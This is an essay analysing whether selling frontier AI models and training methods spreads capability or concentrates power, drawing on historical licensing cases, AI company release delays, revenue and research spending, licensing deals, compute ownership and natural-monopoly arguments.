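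Even at its strongest, Boulton and Watt's steam engine monopoly did not let them dominate the industries that used steam. Mine owners kept two thirds of the savings from the engines. Everyone also knew the year the payments would stop, whereas a trade secret in AI has no set expiry date.

### Arm, a company that lives on designs

Arm, a British company founded in 1990, designs processors and earns its money by licensing the designs to companies that turn them into chips. Of the companies discussed here, it is the most similar to Larch in the scenario. A customer pays a fee for access to a design and then a royalty on every chip. In the year to March 2023, more than 260 companies shipped some 30 billion chips based on Arm's designs. Arm's revenue was about $2.7 billion, including about $1.7 billion in royalties, or less than six cents a chip. It spent about $1.1 billion on research and development,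 so in this case the sales paid for the next designs.

Nearly every smartphone contains an Arm-based processor, and Apple, Qualcomm, Samsung and others compete with chips that run the same basic instructions. No phone maker has been able to shut the others out by owning the processor design, but all of them came to depend on Arm. When Nvidia agreed to buy Arm for $40 billion in 2020, regulators and some of Arm's customers objected that Nvidia would control technology its competitors needed, and Nvidia abandoned the deal in 2022. That year Arm sued Qualcomm over whether Qualcomm's licences covered designs from a start-up Qualcomm had bought. The case showed how vulnerable a licensee can be to a dispute over its licences, although a jury mostly sided with Qualcomm in 2024.

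Arm could sell to everyone partly because it did not compete with its customers. That has begun to change. In July 2025 its chief executive, Rene Haas, said that Arm was investing in developing its own chips. A company that sells designs and also uses them has to decide, as Larch does, whether its next design is worth more in its own products than sold to others.

### Where AI differs

Larch would be selling under worse conditions than any of these owners.

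| Invention | Did the owner compete with its licensees? | How could the owner detect use? | What did licensees still need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | Rarely, outside telephones | Licensees sold the devices openly | A factory and trained engineers |
| Gene splicing | No | Drug makers had to explain their manufacturing to regulators | Laboratories, clinical trials and a sales force |
| Watt's engine | Not with the mines and mills that ran it | A counter on the engine | Coal and a use for the power |
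| Arm's designs | Hardly at all until recently | Licensees reported the chips they sold | Chip factories, which other companies owned |
| Larch's procedure | Yes | It mostly couldn't | Compute, data and staff |

The last column matters most for the spread of power. Texas Instruments did not need Bell's factory to make its transistors, and Arm's customers could use chip manufacturers that had no stake in Arm. The important exception was telephones, where Bell owned the network and the licences failed. AI developers need very large amounts of compute, much of which belongs to companies that also build AI, so some of Larch's customers may be more like the telephone makers than Texas Instruments.

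None of these inventions improved itself, either. Transistors eventually helped engineers design better transistors by making better computers possible, but this took years and needed people at every step. Bell licensed the transistor widely about four years after inventing it, and its customers still had time to catch up with Bell and in some cases overtake it. If AI were speeding up Larch's research, Larch's customers could not wait that long without falling too far behind to catch up.

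These owners also did not give up a chance of decisive strategic advantage by selling. Bell could not have dominated the world by keeping the transistor to itself, and it was under pressure from a government lawsuit to share it. Its decision is good evidence that a company under that kind of pressure will license a major invention cheaply, but we can infer little from it about a company that expects its next discovery to put it permanently ahead.

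## Are AI systems sold as soon as they exist, and does the income pay for research?

Bell took about four years to license the transistor widely. AI companies usually sell access to a new model within months of training it, but they rarely sell the methods used to make it. The best evidence on whether these sales pay for research comes from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 before listing its shares.

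### From the end of training to the first sale

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Microsoft, which had a licence, had already been running the model in its Bing search engine for five weeks. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and also waited until March 2023 to release it. Anthropic said that it had chosen to use the model for safety research first, and had begun to offer it once the gap between Claude and publicly available models was smaller. Waiting to sell a model until its lead has shrunk is nearly the reverse of the selling scenario.

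Competition later put developers under pressure to shorten these delays. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some safety testers days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Developers seldom announce when they finish training a model, so outsiders can't calculate the usual delay or say with confidence how much it has changed.

Some models reach a few customers long before everyone else. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later the company offered it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. The company said it didn't plan a general release. Anthropic has since sold a single model on two sets of terms. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying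 model with different safeguards, and Anthropic restricts Mythos to approved customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Other models stay inside the company. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for many months. Outsiders learned about the model because OpenAI had a result to publicize. A developer whose model mainly helped with its own research would have less reason to mention it.

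Developers can use a model before they sell it. According to Fudan University's summary of a company document, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to Anthropic's internal software by May 2026, compared with less than 10% before early 2025. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of research progress, and the figures don't separate unreleased models from those already on sale. But they show that Anthropic uses Claude heavily, so even a short period of using a model before its release could benefit the company.

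### Anthropic's delays in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that the industry should slow down and listed several delays the company had already accepted. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that this delay is "very substantial" given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

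Two other delays affected models that already existed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, the company will now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

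Pausing a release lengthens a developer's private lead, while the 14-day wait before the developer uses the model itself shortens it. Suppose Larch puts a model on sale eight weeks after finishing it, and the model makes AI research 50% faster. If Larch uses it from the first day, it does twelve weeks of work in those eight weeks and gains four weeks on its customers. If it waits 14 days first, it gains three. If it waits 14 days but doesn't release the model until six months after finishing it, it gains about twelve. Pausing a release may well be right for safety, but it increases the developer's lead over its customers unless the developer also restricts its own use of the model, as Anthropic did in one case.

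Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei wants a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before any developer uses a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. In the eight-week example, a 60-day wait would remove Larch's head start, because the model would already be on sale by then. It would do less to reduce the gap between Larch and rivals that have strong unreleased models of their own, and that gap may matter more.

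Anthropic has a strong motive to keep such waits short when it acts alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that its core business plan was to automate AI research, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports that the company expects its models to be able to accelerate AI development "dramatically" soon. The company was considering whether to require human approval for some research tasks that its models now do automatically. If Anthropic is right about the acceleration, a few months of private use will be worth much more than it was with GPT-4.

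### What customers can buy

Almost everything the leading developers sell is hosted access. Sacra reports that in the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue from usage-based charges and 21% from subscriptions. These add up to 100%, so if Anthropic licenses any methods, the income is too small to be listed separately. Amodei wrote that Anthropic publishes technical work on safety partly so that competitors will adopt it. The company keeps private most of the methods that make Claude more capable.

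Some developers install models on the customer's computers. Zhipu, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, earned about 85% of its revenue this way in the first half of 2025, mostly from businesses and public bodies that wanted to keep their data on their own machines. These customers hold the weights, so they could keep running the model after a dispute with Zhipu. They are also paying for installation and support, since many of Zhipu's models are free to download.

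Some licences do cover methods, and the most important is OpenAI's with Microsoft. In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time. Other customers could still send requests to the model through OpenAI, but only Microsoft received the model itself. Neither company published a price. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and its commitments later grew to about $13 billion, so it's hard to tell how much it paid for the technology and how much for a share of the business.

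Microsoft's licence under the early agreements did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had therefore sold its technology in advance to one very large customer, but kept the one invention that could have decided who held power.

The companies changed this in October 2025. Microsoft, which now owned about 27% of OpenAI, received rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or sooner if a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft also accepted limits on how much compute it could use if it used OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI before the panel confirmed this.

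OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is the closest public agreement in the AI industry to Larch's licence, but it gives the selling scenario only limited support. OpenAI was willing to share both weights and methods with a company that could compete with it. But it shared them with only one company, which was also a large shareholder and its main supplier of compute. Microsoft could also lose access to new methods when, on the theory of recursive self-improvement, they would become most valuable.

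In April 2026 the two companies revised the agreement again. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from those products. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue, reportedly 20%, until 2030 or until the payments reach a cap. So OpenAI now pays royalties to the company it supplied with technology, because Microsoft's main payment was its initial investment.

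### Apple's deal with Google, and licences that come with staff

A buyer as large as Apple can get a low price for an AI model when three developers have models that would do the job. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's own models would be based on Google's Gemini models. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year, and that Anthropic had asked for several billion in earlier talks. The reported price for one of the world's best models was about a twentieth of the roughly $20 billion that Google paid Apple in 2022 to be the default search engine on Apple's devices.

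Apple may have bought more than access to Gemini. The Information reported in March 2026 that Apple can run Gemini in its own data centres and train smaller models on Gemini's answers. That would be distillation with the owner's permission, and Apple would keep the smaller models even if the partnership ended.

Several other deals have combined a non-exclusive licence with the hiring of the seller's staff:

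| Buyer and seller | Date | What the buyer received | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | A licence to Inflection's models, two of its founders and most of its staff | $650 million |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | A licence to Character.AI's language model technology, both founders and part of the research team | $2.7 billion |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | A licence to some of Windsurf's coding technology, its chief executive and some researchers | $2.4 billion |
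| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | A licence to Groq's technology for running models, its founder and other senior staff | $20 billion |

All four prices come from press reports, and they are a poor guide to what an algorithm is worth by itself. A buyer that hires the inventors also gets knowledge that no document contains, as Bell's licensees did from its engineers. It also avoids buying the whole company, a purchase that regulators might examine more closely or block. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google made the Character.AI deal chiefly to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-founder who had helped invent the transformer while working at Google.

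These sales didn't start the cycle of selling and research that the scenario describes. Much of Google's payment went to Character.AI's shareholders. A few months later, Character.AI's interim chief executive told the Financial Times that the company had given up building large language models because they had become too expensive, and it switched to models that others had released. Inflection also stopped trying to build frontier models. In both cases, the method and the researchers moved from a small developer to a very large one. Groq kept its cloud business, but Nvidia, which already dominated the market for AI chips, hired the people who had designed one of the main alternatives.

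### How much of the research do sales pay for?

Anthropic's sales now cover nearly all its operating costs, including research. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Sacra, compared with $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Its operating loss was about $1.3 billion, so sales covered 96% of its roughly $34.5 billion in operating costs. Some of those costs, such as shares given to staff, were not paid in cash, and the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

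The same accounts show a much larger net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94 billion of it came from a rise in the value of securities Anthropic had issued to investors, which cost it no cash.

Outside investors were far more important a year earlier. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, including an accounting charge of $34 billion. Without that charge, it lost $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, so sales covered a little over a third of its costs and investors paid for the rest.

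The published figures don't show exactly how much of this was research. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, notes that the company's 80% profit margin excludes the cost of training models. If that margin applied throughout the first half of 2026, serving customers cost about $3.3 billion of the $16.3 billion in revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total compute and infrastructure cost. Subtracting the cost of serving customers from that $8.945 billion leaves about $5.7 billion for other purposes, presumably mostly training and experiments. On that rough estimate, Anthropic spent about a third of its revenue on compute for research, not including researchers' pay.

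OpenAI's position is harder to judge. It had reportedly put off its own share sale until 2027 (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*), so most of what outsiders know about its accounts comes from the press. Brookhart, Huang and Patel estimated in July that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year. Sacra put Anthropic's annual rate that month at $65 billion, which would leave about $35 billion for OpenAI, though the two estimates may not measure the same thing.

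The most detailed figures for OpenAI's research spending are older. The Information reported that OpenAI had revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $6.7 billion on research and development. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and $2 billion to running models for customers. Most of the research compute went to experiments and unreleased models, not to the final training of the models it sold.

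| Developer | Period | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion, all operating costs |
| OpenAI | January to June 2025 | $4.3 billion, reported | $6.7 billion, research and development only, reported |
| Zhipu | January to June 2025 | 191 million yuan | 1.59 billion yuan, research and development only |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $53 million | $180 million, research and development only |

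The figures for Zhipu and MiniMax, which both release open-weight models, come from their prospectuses. Zhipu spent about eight times its revenue on research, and MiniMax more than three times. Only Anthropic's figures are from 2026, and it was also losing heavily in 2025, so the table doesn't prove that open-weight developers are worse at covering their costs. But even in the first half of 2025, Anthropic had more than 40 times Zhipu's revenue. A developer can pay for frontier research out of sales only if those sales are very large.

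### What investors are paying for now

Investors have given Anthropic far more than it has used. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that by the end of June only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the public share sale in November raised another $81 billion, the most on record.

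The money is mainly for future compute. By the autumn Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, half of it before 2031. About $70 billion falls due in the year from October 2026. Its revenue from July to September was $17 billion, so four more quarters like that one would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than that year's commitments even before it pays staff. Anthropic's sales cover its current spending, but they have to keep growing quickly to meet these commitments.

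Costs are growing quickly too. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending on compute was 58% of revenue that quarter, up from 48% the quarter before, largely because Anthropic had to rent extra capacity at short notice. Williams thought the company could easily meet its commitments if revenue kept growing exponentially, but might struggle if demand for its products was close to its limit.

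Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now* reports pledges of up to $25 billion from Amazon and up to $40 billion from Google, and Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion with each of them on computing. Google's investment helps a competitor build better models, but much of the money comes back as payment for Google's computers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company's strategic business partners hold mainly non-voting shares, and that a company controlled by its founders has just over half the votes on most shareholder matters. So these investors usually can't outvote the founders, but Anthropic would find it hard to train its next model without their data centres.

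The evidence on the third claim, that sales fund the next advance, has therefore changed a great deal in a year. Until 2025, investors paid for most research at OpenAI and Anthropic because they expected later sales. In 2026 one of the two companies began to cover its costs from its own income. It earned that income by renting out its models while keeping the methods, so its customers have helped pay for discoveries that they won't receive.

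### Spreading a discovery reduces what it earns

In this scenario, a developer has to let others have each discovery quickly and also earn enough from it to pay for the next one. Each of these makes the other harder.

Suppose Larch spends $3 billion on a model that it will replace after six months. The model earns $1 billion a month, after the cost of serving customers, until a competitor sells something equally good. After that, Larch's model earns $100 million a month. If the competitor takes the full six months to catch up, Larch earns $6 billion, twice what the model cost. If the competitor catches up in two months, Larch earns $2.4 billion, which isn't enough to pay for another model of the same size. Larch needs to stay ahead for about 2.7 months to break even.

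Larch could license its training procedure on the first day and help five rivals catch up in two months instead of six. It would lose $3.6 billion in sales, so each rival would have to pay at least $720 million to cover the loss. They might not be willing to pay that much, since each could expect the other four to be selling the same thing.

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and seven cents by October 2024. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on various tests had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. A developer that stopped research and kept selling an old model would soon earn almost nothing.

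The price of the newest models has fallen far less. In March 2024 Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens of input and $75 per million tokens of output for Claude 3 Opus, its best model at the time. Sacra lists Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50, a fall of a third in two and a half years. Customers pay high prices for a model while it is among the best available, and the price drops as others catch up. Most of the income that pays for research comes from that short lead, and selling the methods immediately would remove that lead.

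Revenue can rise as prices fall if customers respond by using the models more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts reduced its growth by only about a tenth. Revenue rose partly because customers increasingly use models as agents, which may call a model hundreds of times in a single task. So far, lower prices have not stopped sales from paying for research, but this depends on demand that has grown more than tenfold in a year.

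Competitors can force Larch's prices down without having its method. Sacra reports that Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, instead of relying entirely on Claude. Another Anthropic customer, the contract-review company Spellbook, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic started selling its own legal product. Anthropic also gives up income when it enforces its terms. It estimates that customers who were breaking them supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue, or roughly $2 billion in nine months.

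### Who pays for models that anyone can download?

Open-weight developers release their models' weights immediately and for free, so the conflict is sharpest for them. Once Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American companies such as Fireworks could host it and sell access. Fireworks' customers pay Fireworks, and Moonshot gets only what its licence or a separate agreement provides.

Most of these developers fund their research with money that doesn't come from selling model weights. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, set up DeepSeek and paid for its early research with spare trading profits. Alibaba releases many of its Qwen models and sells cloud computing to people who want to run them. Zhipu and MiniMax each raised more than $500 million when they listed their shares in January 2026, from investors who hope the companies will one day have more to sell. That money paid for research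 that their sales could not cover.

China's price war of 2024 shows how this money affects developers that depend on sales. In May, DeepSeek released an open-weight model, V2, with a new design that needed much less memory to run, and charged about one yuan (14 cents) per million tokens of input. Within about two weeks Alibaba had cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and Baidu had made two of its models free. Alibaba and Baidu hadn't had time to train new models with DeepSeek's design, but they could afford the cuts because they had other businesses. A start-up that depended on model sales had to match the cuts or lose its customers.

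Support from another business can end when the owner's interests change. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2024 that Meta could release its Llama models because it didn't make its money by selling access to AI. Its advertising revenue that year was about $160 billion. Yet in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI laboratory, without the weights. Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest Qwen models for its own cloud service. Both companies could have afforded to give those models away, but evidently expected to gain more by keeping them.

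## Does wide sale lead to many powerful actors or to a few?

Meta and Alibaba kept back the weights of some models, but people can use those models through the companies' services. They can't run the models themselves without the owner's permission. A discovery can therefore reach millions of people while one company controls it.

Suppose a million businesses rent Larch's best model and together get far more work out of it than Larch does. If Larch closed their accounts, they would lose the model's abilities the same day, and Larch would still have them. Counting users would therefore overstate how widely advanced AI had spread. If the businesses held the weights instead, they would lose only the next version in a dispute with Larch.

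Larch needs its customers' money, which gives them some protection, though much more as a group than individually, since a single account brings in about a millionth of Larch's revenue. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf could still offer other developers' models, so it didn't lose its whole business. If only one developer had a model that good, customers it cut off couldn't get a comparable one elsewhere.

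### Buying AI from another country

A foreign customer has to worry about governments as well as the supplier. In July 2025, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended the refiner's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Among AI companies, OpenAI began blocking access from China in July 2024, and Anthropic banned companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, wherever they operate.

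A country whose hospitals and tax offices ran on a rented foreign model would be more exposed than Nayara was. Contracts with several suppliers would help little if all of them were American and the American government ordered them to stop supplying the country.

Holding the weights removes much of this dependence. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that a customer can run an open-weight model on trusted domestic machines without sending any requests to the developer. This matters especially for Chinese models, because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence. Running the model domestically does not remove risks from how the developer trained it, so the customer has to test for those separately.

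The customer also needs machines to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it would take 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold one copy. A European ministry that switched from a hosted American model to its own copy of K3 would still buy American chips. But a chip supplier that stops selling can't easily switch off the chips it has already sold, so the ministry would have years to adjust.

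### What a delay costs

A buyer that can train its own models is even more independent, but it may get each new method late. In the earlier example, Larch trained its own model before selling the procedure, which put its customers three months behind.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate how much extra compute would make up for those three months. It combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, then compares ability with the compute used in training. Its central estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a buyer *t* years behind needs 6 to the power *t* times as much compute as the seller to get the same result.

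| Pace of algorithmic progress | Compute needed by a buyer three months behind | Compute needed by a buyer a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 1.6 times the seller's | 6 times the seller's |
| Twice as fast | 2.4 times | 36 times |
| Ten times as fast | 88 times | 60 million times |

In the bottom row, three months count as 30 months, or 2.5 years, at today's pace, so the factor is 6 to the power 2.5, or about 88. The figure of 60 million is mainly a reason to doubt that such a pace could last a whole year, because nobody knows whether algorithms can improve that much.

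The middle row may be closest to the present. In November, AP (2026) reported an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate covers all of Anthropic's research, not just the efficiency of its algorithms, so it matches the row only loosely.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, so a three-month delay could mean anything from no loss to a loss by a factor of 2.7. Their central estimate rose to ninefold when they looked only at the most efficient models of each period. The pace may also have changed since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. The models' errors have fallen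 about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. But more compute also reduces these errors, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that progress on tests of the finished models' abilities has not sped up as much.

These factors measure efficiency rather than power. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a model's ability rises by the same amount each time its training compute doubles. If Larch and a buyer have equal compute, a factor of 1.6 separates their models by only about an eighth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Even a factor of 88 separates them by only about one and a third times that gap.

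The larger gap would still matter a great deal. Ho and colleagues found that models with higher scores can complete tasks that take people longer. By their formula, fitted to models from 2025 and earlier, a factor of 88 in compute corresponds to tasks about 16 times as long. If the buyer's model could do a day of engineering work without help, Larch's could do about three weeks of it. Larch could use this advantage at once to write software or break into computers. Turning it into factories or weapons would take much longer and require land, suppliers and permits that Larch's rivals or its government could withhold.

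### The same method with different amounts of compute

A licence can remove the delay and still leave the buyer far behind. Suppose Larch teaches a customer a new procedure on the day Larch discovers it, but the customer has a tenth of Larch's compute. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they take about 15 months to improve tenfold, so the customer can train a model about as good as the one Larch could have trained 15 months earlier. A rival with as much compute as Larch could train a much better model, even if it got the procedure three months later.

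If research were ten times as fast, a tenfold advantage in compute would be worth only about six weeks of progress. The rival that waited three months, rather than the one with less compute, would then be further behind.

A licence may even widen the gap between large and small buyers. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become more useful as the runs get larger. Suppose Larch's procedure doubles what a developer with 10 units of compute can do, but increases what a developer with 1 unit can do by only half. The two developers then have the equivalent of 20 units and 1.5 units, so the larger one's advantage has grown from 10 times to about 13 times.

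Compute also helps determine who finds the next method, because researchers need it to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. By this formula, a developer with ten times the compute and the same researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast. If AI systems did all the research, the extra compute could also run ten times as many of them, and progress would be ten times as fast.

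METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share is less than half, because a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more compute to test their ideas. If that is right, a small developer that rents the same AI assistants as Anthropic will speed up by much less than Anthropic has.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the best evidence that methods matter more than outsiders thought. Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some gains came only from improvements to later stages of training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after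 the first stage, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of finished models' abilities.

Many organisations could afford a run of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so the run would take about 32,000 of them three months. At $3 an hour per chip, that would cost about $210 million, or roughly 2% of the latest quarterly compute bill that You reported for Anthropic.

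Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are consistent, because a developer also needs compute to run all the experiments that lead to a method and to serve its customers. A company that licenses the method can skip the experiments. Kaplan's figures therefore strengthen the case that a sale could create new competitors, at least for one generation of models. Those competitors would have to pay for their own experiments to find the next method.

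Some plans for controlling AI assume that developers can safely publish their algorithms because only a few very large, closely watched data centres could use them. backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, drew the more worrying conclusion from Kaplan's figures that smaller data centres might be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had made this claim about most of its 2026 models, not all, so its strongest ones may have used more.

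Some developers now have better methods than others. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic protects that advantage. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

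### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It found that Google alone had roughly a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, mostly in chips Google had designed itself.

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the best models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. xAI owned most of its compute before SpaceX acquired it. The three developers together probably had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, out of about 16 million in operation.

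So these three developers were using at most a quarter of the world's AI compute. This is good for the selling scenario, because a company that bought Larch's procedure would not have to get its chips from Larch, but it would probably have to rent them from one of five American companies. Google and Meta build leading models themselves, Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The buyer would be better off than the telephone makers who needed Bell's network, since it could choose among several owners, but all of those owners would have some reason to favour another developer.

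AI hardware is more spread out than its ownership. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's figures for more than 60 very large data centres that were running or under construction in July 2026. Together they accounted for about 27% of the world's AI compute. Most of the largest were in the United States, and China had three of the top 60. Several companies therefore own compute, but the distribution among countries looks much closer to a unipolar outcome.

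Control of compute may soon become more concentrated. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He expects them to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Each generation of chips does three to five times as much work for the same power, so whoever gets the newest chips soon has more compute than everyone who bought earlier. The forecast assumes that both companies can keep paying for this growth, which depends on their sales still rising very quickly.

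### The case for a natural monopoly

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly, mainly because training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs very little.

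Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion a year and each task it performs costs another 10 cents. A company that sells 10 billion tasks a year has an average cost of 20 cents per task. If five companies each train such a model and split those sales equally, each has an average cost of 60 cents. A company that sells more than the others can therefore undercut them, win their customers and lower its average cost further.

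Vipra and Korinek thought other features of the industry would add to this effect. One company can adapt a single model to many uses more cheaply than many companies can each build their own. Early leaders gain customers and experience, while newcomers struggle to get enough data, chips and skilled staff. They were especially concerned because the market for such models could eventually include the whole economy, and a company that dominated it could take over the businesses of its customers.

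They expected one or a few producers at the frontier and intense competition behind it, where many developers were already releasing open models. They did not predict that one company would necessarily win. They were also disputing a Google engineer's claim, in a memo leaked in May 2023, that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection from competitors.

Three years later, a few companies produce frontier models and none has a monopoly. OpenAI was the clear leader when Vipra and Korinek wrote, but by July 2026 Anthropic was apparently earning considerably more. Three of today's significant developers, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, started only in 2023. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 points of one another on their scale, which was four or five months of progress at the rate the frontier was moving. Among less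 advanced models, competition has been at least as strong as Vipra and Korinek expected, and prices for older levels of ability have collapsed.

No company has taken the whole market, partly because serving customers turned out to be expensive. Anthropic seems to have spent about a fifth of its revenue on it in the first half of 2026. A developer that runs short of chips can't take all its rivals' customers, however good its model is.

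However, competing at the frontier has become far more expensive. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to You. In 2023 a new company could enter for a few hundred million dollars, but matching Anthropic's whole research programme would now take many billions each year. Licensing Larch's procedure would reduce a newcomer's research costs, but not the cost of serving customers.

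### How far behind are the open-weight models?

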